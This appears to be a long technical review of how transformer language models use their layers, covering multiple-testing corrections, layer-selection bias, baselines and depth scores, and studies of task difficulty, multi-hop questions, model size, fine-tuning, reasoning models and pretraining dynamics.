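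The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among all the results that researchers declare significant. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, describe the rule. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest i for which

p(i) ≤ (i/m) · q

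where q is the rate to be tolerated, often 0.05. The i smallest p-values then count as significant.

Suppose the six smallest of 32 p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first six limits are 0.0016, 0.0031, 0.0047, 0.0063, 0.0078 and 0.0094, so four layers pass. Without a correction, six would pass. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/32, would keep only one.

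Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure also works for some kinds of positive dependence, including one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics without negative correlations. Tests on hidden states probably come close to meeting this condition. Tests on individual updates may not, since neighbouring updates often oppose each other. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes the procedure valid under any dependence, but with 32 layers this makes every limit about four times as strict.

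This kind of correction cannot show whether a real difference is specific to one model. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) therefore reports an effect at a given depth only if it is significant after correction in all four models studied and has the same direction in each.

### A test for bands of layers

Brain researchers have the same problem with recordings that cover thousands of time points. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, showed how they can build tests by shuffling the experimental conditions. A cluster-based permutation test does this for whole runs of neighbouring points. With layers in place of time points, the steps in FieldTrip's *Cluster-based permutation tests on event-related fields*, a software tutorial, are as follows:

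1. Compute a t-value for the difference between the conditions at every layer.
2. Keep the layers whose t-values exceed a threshold, and join neighbours with the same sign into clusters.
3. Add up the t-values in each cluster and record the largest total, ignoring signs.
4. Shuffle the condition labels among the prompts, moving each prompt's whole profile together, and repeat steps 1 to 3. Do this many times.
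5. Calculate how often the shuffled data produce a total at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If prompts come in matched pairs, the shuffle should swap condition labels only within each pair. Swapping labels leaves each profile whole, so the shuffled data keep the correlation between layers and contain as many chance runs as expected without a real effect.

For example, suppose layers 14 to 19 have t-values of 2.3, 3.1, 3.8, 3.5, 2.6 and 2.2, which add up to 17.5. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a total at least this large, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.013. (Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements.)

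Frossard and Renaud (2021) explain in *The Cluster Depth Tests* that a significant cluster supports only the claim that the conditions differ somewhere within it. This result therefore does not show that the effect begins at layer 14. A layer just outside the true effect can exceed the threshold by chance, join the cluster, and look significant because of the cluster's total. Sassenhagen and Draschkow warn in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect* that researchers often overlook this when they report when an effect starts or ends.

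A max-T test supports claims about single layers. For each shuffle of the data, it records the largest t-value from any layer, and a layer counts as significant if its real t-value exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima. Frossard and Renaud's own method instead compares the first layer of a cluster with the first layers of clusters in shuffled data, then does the same for later positions. It assumes that the noise has the same statistical properties along the whole profile, which is doubtful for transformers because their first and last layers differ so much from the rest.

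Even a correctly located band of layers does not show which layers produced the difference between conditions. If layer 14 writes the difference and the later layers only carry it forward, the hidden states may differ significantly from layer 14 to the end. Testing each layer's update instead of the hidden states would show whether the later layers contribute to the difference.

### Choosing the best layer

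Many papers report only the layer with the highest score. If researchers choose that layer using the same data they report the score on, the score is too high. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70 per cent at all 32 layers, and each layer is tested on its own 100 questions. The best layer will then score about 79 or 80 per cent on average, and will appear nine or ten points better than the last layer. Testing every layer on the same questions makes the errors correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

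The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and score it once on separate test data. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, define the cost of skipping this step as

selection penalty = best test score at any layer − test score at the layer chosen on validation data

These results come from models of brain recordings, not language. The penalty averaged 0.034 across 36 model-task combinations, with a maximum of 0.191. In nine of the 36, it reversed the ranking of the best layer and the output layer.

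Picking the best layer by its score can inflate that score only slightly. Acharya and colleagues, who chose each layer by cross-validation, found that picking the peak directly would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) attributes its small selection bias to smooth profiles, in which the three best layers differed by less than 0.015. In a smooth profile, small errors barely change the best score but can move the peak by several layers. A study that claims a shift in the best layer should therefore repeat the selection on resampled prompts and report how much the layer moves.

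### Baselines

An untrained copy of the model shows how much of a depth profile comes from the architecture and the input. Fernando and Guitchounts used untrained OLMo for this purpose. In one brain-recording model that Jeon and colleagues tested, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.708 at an early stage, and the signal was lost in later stages. An untrained copy had the same early peak, so training had not created it.

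Running the analysis on shuffled labels shows what score it produces when there is nothing to find. Researchers should repeat the whole analysis on each shuffle, including the choice of layer, or the baseline will lack the selection bias of the real result. The number of shuffles determines the smallest possible p-value. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) used 200 shuffles, so its p-values could not fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. With that many shuffles, no result in a study of 32 layers could pass a Bonferroni correction across layers.

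Shuffling cannot detect shortcuts in the prompts, so Acharya and colleagues compared their probes with predictors that used only superficial properties of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. After they removed the question, part of the last-letter signal seemed to remain when they measured it against a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but essentially none remained against the stronger predictors.

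Hard questions are often longer than easy ones, so a fair comparison needs prompts with the same number of tokens and, ideally, the same ending. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. When Acharya and colleagues changed the opening of a sentence from "The word" to "In the word", probe accuracy at the word itself rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. Wording alone could therefore explain a difference of that size between easy and hard questions.

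Comparing a chosen direction with random ones tests whether it is special, but a completely random direction is too weak a baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, it typically captures only about a sixty-fourth of a vector's length, whereas hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. A fairer baseline is the difference between the average hidden states of two arbitrary groups of prompts. Interventions need a fair baseline too. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, for example, compares the changes it makes to hidden states against random noise of the same size.

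### One number for a whole profile

Csordás and colleagues summarise a profile by its depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the importance of layer l, measured, for example, by how much skipping that layer changes later computations. The score rises when later layers account for a larger share of the total importance.

Profiles with very different shapes can have the same score. In this invented eight-layer model, easy questions rely on the middle layers and hard ones on both ends:

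| | Importance of layers 1 to 8 | Depth score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0, 0, 1, 4, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Hard questions | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

The standard deviation, weighted the same way, separates these two profiles. Plotting the cumulative share of importance is a more general method. By layer 2, the share is zero for easy questions and 50 per cent for hard ones.

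The score can also rise without any later layer becoming more important. For example, four layers with an importance of 2 each have a score of 2.5, but if the importance of layer 1 falls to zero, the score rises to 3. Doubling the importance of every layer leaves the score unchanged because the formula divides by the total importance.

A depth score also needs a reference value. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) calculated a similar average for attention heads that a method had linked to bias. In a Qwen model the average was 11.72, compared with 13.5 for an even spread over the layers. The method's original result was a concentration in late layers, but the heads were earlier than chance in seven of eight versions of the analysis and late in none.

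### A checklist

- Do both profiles come from equivalent tokens, in prompts of equal length?
- Is the shift in depth larger than the gap between measured layers?
- Does the difference remain after division by the stream's length?
- Did the researchers fit directions and choose layers on data that they did not use for the final scores?
- How many independent texts, seeds or models does the result rest on?
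- Does the correction cover every layer tested, and does a claim about where an effect starts rest on a test of single layers?
- Would an untrained copy or an arbitrary split of the prompts produce a similar profile?
- Do the full profiles appear beside any summary number?

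## How depth use varies with task, model and training

A step that depends on an earlier step's result must happen in a later layer, so a model that solves problems step by step in one forward pass should use more layers for harder problems. Two studies looked for this effect in pretrained models and did not find it, while a third partly found it.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues calculated the depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance, for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and for MQuAKE questions, which chain up to four facts. They used 20 random examples per level. The score did not rise with difficulty on either dataset. Their erasure test on an arithmetic question was consistent with this, since the numbers for the last step stopped mattering at about the same depth as those for the first. A model that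 worked through the steps in order would have needed the later numbers until deeper layers.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang compared 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family on HellaSwag (everyday continuations), GSM8K (school word problems) and AIME24 (a high-school mathematics contest). They located a model's effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine between the updates and the stream turns from negative to positive
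- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

They concluded that effective depth is largely the same for all three tasks.

Curth and colleagues instead varied the number of family relations that a model had to combine, from two to ten. In the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the probability of the correct answer began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for all lengths. Patching showed that information about a changed relation spread from its own token to later ones at an earlier layer in longer stories than in shorter ones.

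| Study | What makes a question harder | What the study measures | Tokens | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | A higher MATH level, or more facts to chain | How much each layer affects computation at later tokens | Several positions in the answer | None |
| Hu and colleagues | A different benchmark | Where update directions and lens predictions change | Average over the answer | No consistent effect |
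| Curth and colleagues | More family relations to combine | Where the answer becomes readable, and where its source information sits | One answer token | Some, mainly in larger models |

### Why the results differ

The depth score in these tests measures what the layers at earlier tokens contribute to later ones. The score doesn't change if a model uses ten extra layers to work out the next token and no later token depends on the result. Curth and colleagues studied that next token.

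The score can even fall when a model uses more layers. Suppose that only layers 10 to 20 matter for a short story, and that they matter equally, which gives a score of 15. If a longer story makes the model use layers 6 to 20 equally, it uses four more layers, but the score drops to 13. Curth and colleagues found an earlier start like this with patching, so their result and a flat depth score can both be right.

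Averaging over tokens can hide an effect too. If ten tokens in a 200-token solution each need five more layers than usual, the average rises by only a quarter of a layer. A model that writes out its working may also handle a harder problem by writing more tokens, each no harder to predict than those in the solution to an easier problem.

Curth and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the disagreement with Hu and colleagues: loosely defined difficulty, averages over many tokens, and measures that are hard to interpret. HellaSwag and AIME24 differ in subject, format and length as well as difficulty. Even so, Hu and colleagues' results contain weak evidence of an effect. Their cosine measure places the transition one to four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models, and earlier in none. The lens measures moved in both directions. The evidence is weak because the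 12 models are closely related, but "no consistent change" describes the results better than "no change".

Random samples also contain many questions that the model cannot solve, and there is no reason to expect four steps of computation when a model fails a four-step question. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Llama 3 8B failed on about three quarters of the three-step MQuAKE questions that the study sorted by outcome. Csordás and colleagues mainly tested the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which probably fails less often, but a sample of 20 could still contain few questions whose steps the model combines correctly.

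The positive result also has weaknesses. An answer can take the lead later on hard stories even if the model performs the same computation at the same speed. Suppose that on both an easy story and a hard one, the correct answer's logit is 0 at layer 20 and rises by 1 per layer. If its strongest competitor stays at 4 on the easy story and at 7 on the hard one, the answer takes the lead at layer 25 on the easy story and at layer 28 on the hard one.

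The patching evidence is also mixed. In stories that contained only brothers and sisters before the researchers changed a relation, information tended to reach the last token earlier when the chain was longer. This did not happen in stories with more varied relations, although information still spread from the changed word earlier when the chain was longer. Longer chains also mean longer prompts, and a model might start moving information earlier because there is more text.

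Depth use in pretrained models varies somewhat, but nobody has shown that these models add dependent steps when a question requires them. A stronger test would hold story length constant, vary how many of the story's relations are needed for the answer, and measure depth use at a single token on questions the model answers correctly.

### Does the intermediate answer come too late?

Two-step questions allow a more specific test because researchers know which intermediate result to look for. *Hopping Too Late* used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt so that the model's output describes it. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the researchers looked for John Lennon in the hidden states at the last token of "Imagine".

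In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the whole question correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite knowing both facts separately. This fits the idea that the first step sometimes finishes too late for the second. But the entity appeared later in failures in only four of the six models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. The method found the entity in only 41 to 78 per cent of cases, and the averages cover only those.

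The study then used *back-patching* to give results from late layers more layers of processing. This method takes the hidden state from a later layer, inserts it at the same token in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue from there. For up to 66 per cent of the questions a model had failed, at least one choice of the two layers produced the right answer.

This is good evidence that the upper layers often hold something useful that earlier layers could have processed further. However, 66 per cent is an upper limit on how often lateness causes failure, because a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a question counts as fixable if any one pair succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of hitting the answer by luck, 63 per cent of questions would seem fixable. Real attempts are strongly correlated, so luck probably explains much less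 than that. Repeating the search with unrelated hidden states would measure its effect.

The order of the steps seems clearest in two-step questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, the intermediate entity became decodable from Llama 3 8B's representation of the end of the subject's name at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became decodable from the last token at layer 10.1. With four steps, the final answer was decodable from the last token by layer 4.2, before even the first intermediate entity was decodable from the subject (layer 5.6). *Layer-Order Inversion* attributes this to early feed-forward sublayers recalling many loosely related facts and later attention sublayers selecting among them.

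A model could also reach an early answer through a shortcut if the wording of a long question makes one country or language likely. *Hopping Too Late* reduced this risk by discarding questions that a model could answer without the subject or without the first relation. For example, it would drop the Lennon question if the model also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

Even when a model computes an intermediate result early enough, its upper layers can use it only if they have learned to. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an 8-layer model on invented facts and on two-step questions that combined some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact came from the group used in combinations, but never when it came from the group seen only alone, even though the model had learned the fact and formed the correct intermediate entity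 by layer 5.

The study attributes this failure to training on single facts, which does not train the upper layers to look up a second fact from an internal representation of an entity. When the model answers a question about one fact, the lower layers already produce the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer imitated this conversion almost perfectly for single facts but did worse on two-step questions.

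Two remedies support this account. Training only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states, greatly improved performance on the failing cases. Sharing weights between the bottom four and top four layers also greatly improved it, because whatever the model learns for the first pass is then available in the second. The same explanation may apply to the model that Balesni and colleagues trained, which could not combine facts even when they were stored in the right order.

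Ordinary pretraining seems to develop this ability slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models birth years in the prompt and asked questions that required identifying an intermediate person without naming them. Most models stayed near random guessing. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, began to do better, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. According to the study, larger models trained on more data may do better.

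### Do larger models compute something new?

Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth. The researchers took this to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. The models have 28 and 48 layers, so the comparison required 1,344 maps, and the compute this took limited the study to one pair of models.

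A good linear match shows that one hidden state can be predicted from the other, but not that the models obtained the information in the same way. If one model adds 17 and 25 digit by digit and another has memorised the sum, both may represent 42 afterwards, and a linear map between the two states could be perfect.

The match may also come from content that neither model computed. Both models process the same text, retain information about its tokens, and predict its next word. These similarities alone would make their hidden states partly predictable from each other.

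The error can also be low even when the larger model computes something new. Csordás and colleagues divided the length of the error by the length of the state being predicted. If that state has length 10 and the map predicts all of it except a component of length 1 that the smaller model lacks, the relative error is only 0.1. Yet this component might contain the result that lets the larger model solve a harder problem. Massive activations would lower the error further, because a map can learn large constant entries without using its input.

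The diagonal pattern is still fair evidence that similar content appears in a similar order in both models. To test whether the models also perform the same computation, researchers could predict each layer's update instead of the hidden state, using questions that only the larger model can answer. They could also insert a predicted state into the larger model and check whether it still answers those questions.

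Hu and colleagues measured effective depth in models of different sizes. The table gives their results for the base models on HellaSwag, as a percentage of all layers.

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 61 | 75 | 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 61 | 86 | 89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 58 | 85 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 69 | 95 | 97 |

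Effective depth stays at roughly three fifths to two thirds of the model by the cosine measure. Hu and colleagues infer that larger models have more layers that do not build new features. But the comparison covers only three depths, because the two smallest models have the same number of layers. Those two models also had specialised training in mathematics.

Both lens measures, by contrast, rise with model size. For the overlap in top tokens, the number of layers left after the threshold is 4, 3, 2 and 2. These layers look like a short final stretch that converts the state into the output format, however deep the model is, rather than a fixed fraction of the model. The measures also differ on how much of a single model is effective, with one giving 69 per cent for the 32B model and another giving 97 per cent. Hu and colleagues describe their measures, especially those based on the lens, as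 somewhat unstable.

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models tended to score higher, even after accounting for width. This makes it unlikely that the additional layers do nothing, but it doesn't prove that they improve performance, because deeper models may also differ in their training data.

### Fine-tuning on stories and arithmetic

Pretrained models have to predict all kinds of text, which may leave few layers free for any one task. Curth and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories. They used both full fine-tuning, which changed every weight, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a more constrained method that left the original weights in place and trained small additions to them, here only in the attention sublayers.

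Models trained with either LoRA or full fine-tuning learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training. The LoRA models also solved longer stories, with 11 to 15 relations, and could still model ordinary text. Full fine-tuning made the models worse at longer stories and destroyed their general language ability.

After full fine-tuning, answers became readable much earlier, and they took more layers to emerge for harder stories. After LoRA, the answer became readable with the logit lens at about the same depth regardless of difficulty. Patching, however, showed that difficulty affected both groups of models. For longer chains, information began to mix earlier and finished reaching the last token later. The LoRA models therefore seem to use depth adaptively when measured by patching but not by the logit lens, so the conflict between studies cannot come only from their choice of models.

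The fine-tuned models also began to combine relations at intermediate tokens, before the question appeared. They could do this because every training story asked the same kind of question. A model that computes part of its answer at earlier tokens can use the layers at each of them, so counting layers only at the last token would understate the computation behind the answer.

Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models fail on longer stories because they already use all their depth on the training lengths. Training may instead have damaged these models more broadly, as their loss of general language ability suggests. Both methods used the same learning rate for 20 passes over the data, but full fine-tuning changed far more weights. Comparing the two methods once their models had lost the same amount of general ability would separate these explanations.

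Csordás and colleagues found less flexibility when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. The measured depth of computation increased, but mainly at the last one or two tokens before the answer. The numbers in the question still stopped mattering at the same depth as before. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Curth and colleagues used, which may explain why the model's use of depth changed less.

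Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the training loss covered only the answers. A model that must also predict the questions has to use some of its capacity to spread probability over many possible digits, because the numbers in a question are unpredictable. The effect was even stronger in MoEUT, a looped model that can reuse at one depth what it learned at another.

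On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, leaving the questions out of the loss raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36 to 63 per cent and the ordinary transformer's from 41 to 48. The evidence about depth is weaker because it comes from inspecting four examples by eye, but it suggests that an ordinary transformer can learn to use as much depth as a problem needs, and that general pretraining does little to encourage this.

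### Reasoning models

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning solve much harder problems than their predecessors. This could be because they use more depth at each token or because they produce more tokens. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and found no increase in effective depth. At 14B, for example, the cosine turned positive on HellaSwag at layer 26 in the reasoning version and layer 27 in the other two versions. Their measures are unstable, however. For the 1.5B reasoning model, a lens measure puts effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other tasks. The comparison also can't show how reinforcement learning affects depth use, because the reasoning models learned by imitating another model's reasoning.

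Individual tokens can differ widely in depth even when the average stays the same. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls a token "deep-thinking" if the logit lens's prediction first comes close to the model's final prediction in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. The *deep-thinking ratio* is the share of such tokens in an answer. Common words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while results after an equals sign tend to settle late.

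Answers with a higher ratio were more often correct in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.69. This figure overstates how well the ratio predicts whether a single answer is correct, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by ratio and correlated the groups' averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between answers.

At a higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B became more accurate, but its ratio of deep-thinking tokens to all tokens fell. The researchers suggest that the model moves computation from depth to length, and warn against comparing the ratio across models or settings. The ratio can mislead because it doesn't show the total number of deep-thinking tokens. In their example, a wrong answer of 27,724 tokens had a lower ratio than a correct one of 3,725 tokens (13.9 against 19.0 per cent), but it contained more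 deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850 against 710).

It is also unclear whether the ratio measures effort. On one contest, choosing answers by the ratio over their first 50 tokens gave 94.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.0 per cent for the ratio over whole answers. The first 50 tokens of a long solution usually come before most of the hard steps, so the ratio may partly reflect how a model opens an answer when it has understood the problem.

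Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, looked at change across both layers and tokens. For layer l and token t, they computed

time change = ‖h(l, t) − h(l, t−1)‖

layer change = ‖h(l, t) − h(l−1, t)‖

The layer change is the length of an update. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, layer change and time change both tended to be larger in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, especially near the end. The difference in time change appeared in many of the higher layers, while the difference in layer change appeared in only a few. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special reasoning training, showed little difference in either.

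Furuya and Tanimura combined the time change and the layer change into one score, StALT. At each token, it averages the time change over layers, with weights proportional to exp(layer change), then averages the results over tokens. The score was higher for the reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-4B than for the base version, and higher still when the reasoning-trained version used its thinking mode. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the test problems, its accuracy improved slightly but the score fell steadily. They think the model had begun to rely more on memorised patterns.

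The exponential makes StALT depend on very few layers. If three layers write updates of length 10, 12 and 15, their weights are 0.6, 4.7 and 94.7 per cent. In practice, the score may be little more than the change between neighbouring tokens at whichever layer writes the longest update, so it is a poor measure of how computation is distributed over depth.

StALT also predicts correctness only about as well as solution length does. On GSM8K, its AUROC in three Qwen3 models was 0.81 to 0.84, while ranking solutions from shortest to longest by token count gave 0.82 to 0.83. StALT still had some predictive value among solutions of similar length. But the differences near the end could come from the text itself, for example if correct solutions close with a tidy final answer and failed ones break off. Furuya and Tanimura say that their experiments do not isolate a causal mechanism.

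### Which depth patterns appear first in pretraining?

The clearest account of how depth patterns form comes from models trained on an artificial language. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained models to predict the last symbol of sentences generated from a grammar with three levels of rules. Each rule expands a symbol into two or three others, so a group of neighbouring symbols can look like a phrase without being one, and only the rest of the sentence shows where the real boundaries are.

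Early in training, the models used only the preceding one or two symbols, and a probe could predict the last symbol about as well after a few layers as at the end. Later they learned the deeper rules one level at a time. In the trained 6-layer and 12-layer models, the most abstract part of the sentence's structure was readable from the middle layers onwards, and the second half of the layers gradually improved the prediction.

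When every rule produced exactly three symbols, this division did not appear, and a 3-layer model handled one level of the grammar per layer. When the grammar mixed two-symbol and three-symbol rules, Parley could not get a 3-layer model to reach the best possible loss. With mixed rules, the model needs the refinement in its second half because it has to resolve ambiguity before it can predict well. This is a reason to doubt Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that refinement in the upper half of language models is wasted capacity, though a grammar with eight symbols per level is much simpler than English.

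Studies of real models find that layers take on roughly distinct roles early in training, while the details keep changing. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) related the number of directions in which nearby hidden states vary to the linguistic features of the text. At all seven checkpoints of the Apertus model, this relationship was strongest at the intermediate layer, while early layers mainly reflected length and punctuation. The first Apertus checkpoint comes after substantial training. Earlier Pythia checkpoints showed the pattern emerging, but the two series do not cover the same period, so comparing them does not show when the pattern first appears.

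*Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) skipped each layer in turn at successive checkpoints of five training runs. The layers that mattered most were largely the same at neighbouring checkpoints. The large changes between checkpoints occurred at a minority of layers, often the same ones for different kinds of text.

A stable ranking between neighbouring checkpoints still allows slow drift over the whole of training. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studied how OLMo 2 7B represents questions about people in a text. After 5 billion tokens of training, the representation depended on the person's name. It soon came to depend instead on the order in which the text mentions people, but the layers involved kept changing until late in training.

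Depth use may shift towards later layers during training. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measured how strongly selected concepts at several layers affected the output. Over training, the centre of these effects moved towards later layers in six of seven models when the researchers selected concepts for reconstructing the hidden state, and in all seven when they selected them for their effect through a fixed output layer. The shift was small, and the distribution of effects across layers differed between models. In Pythia, the effects grew strongly over training but were almost equally large at all the layers sampled, while in OLMo they were larger at later layers.
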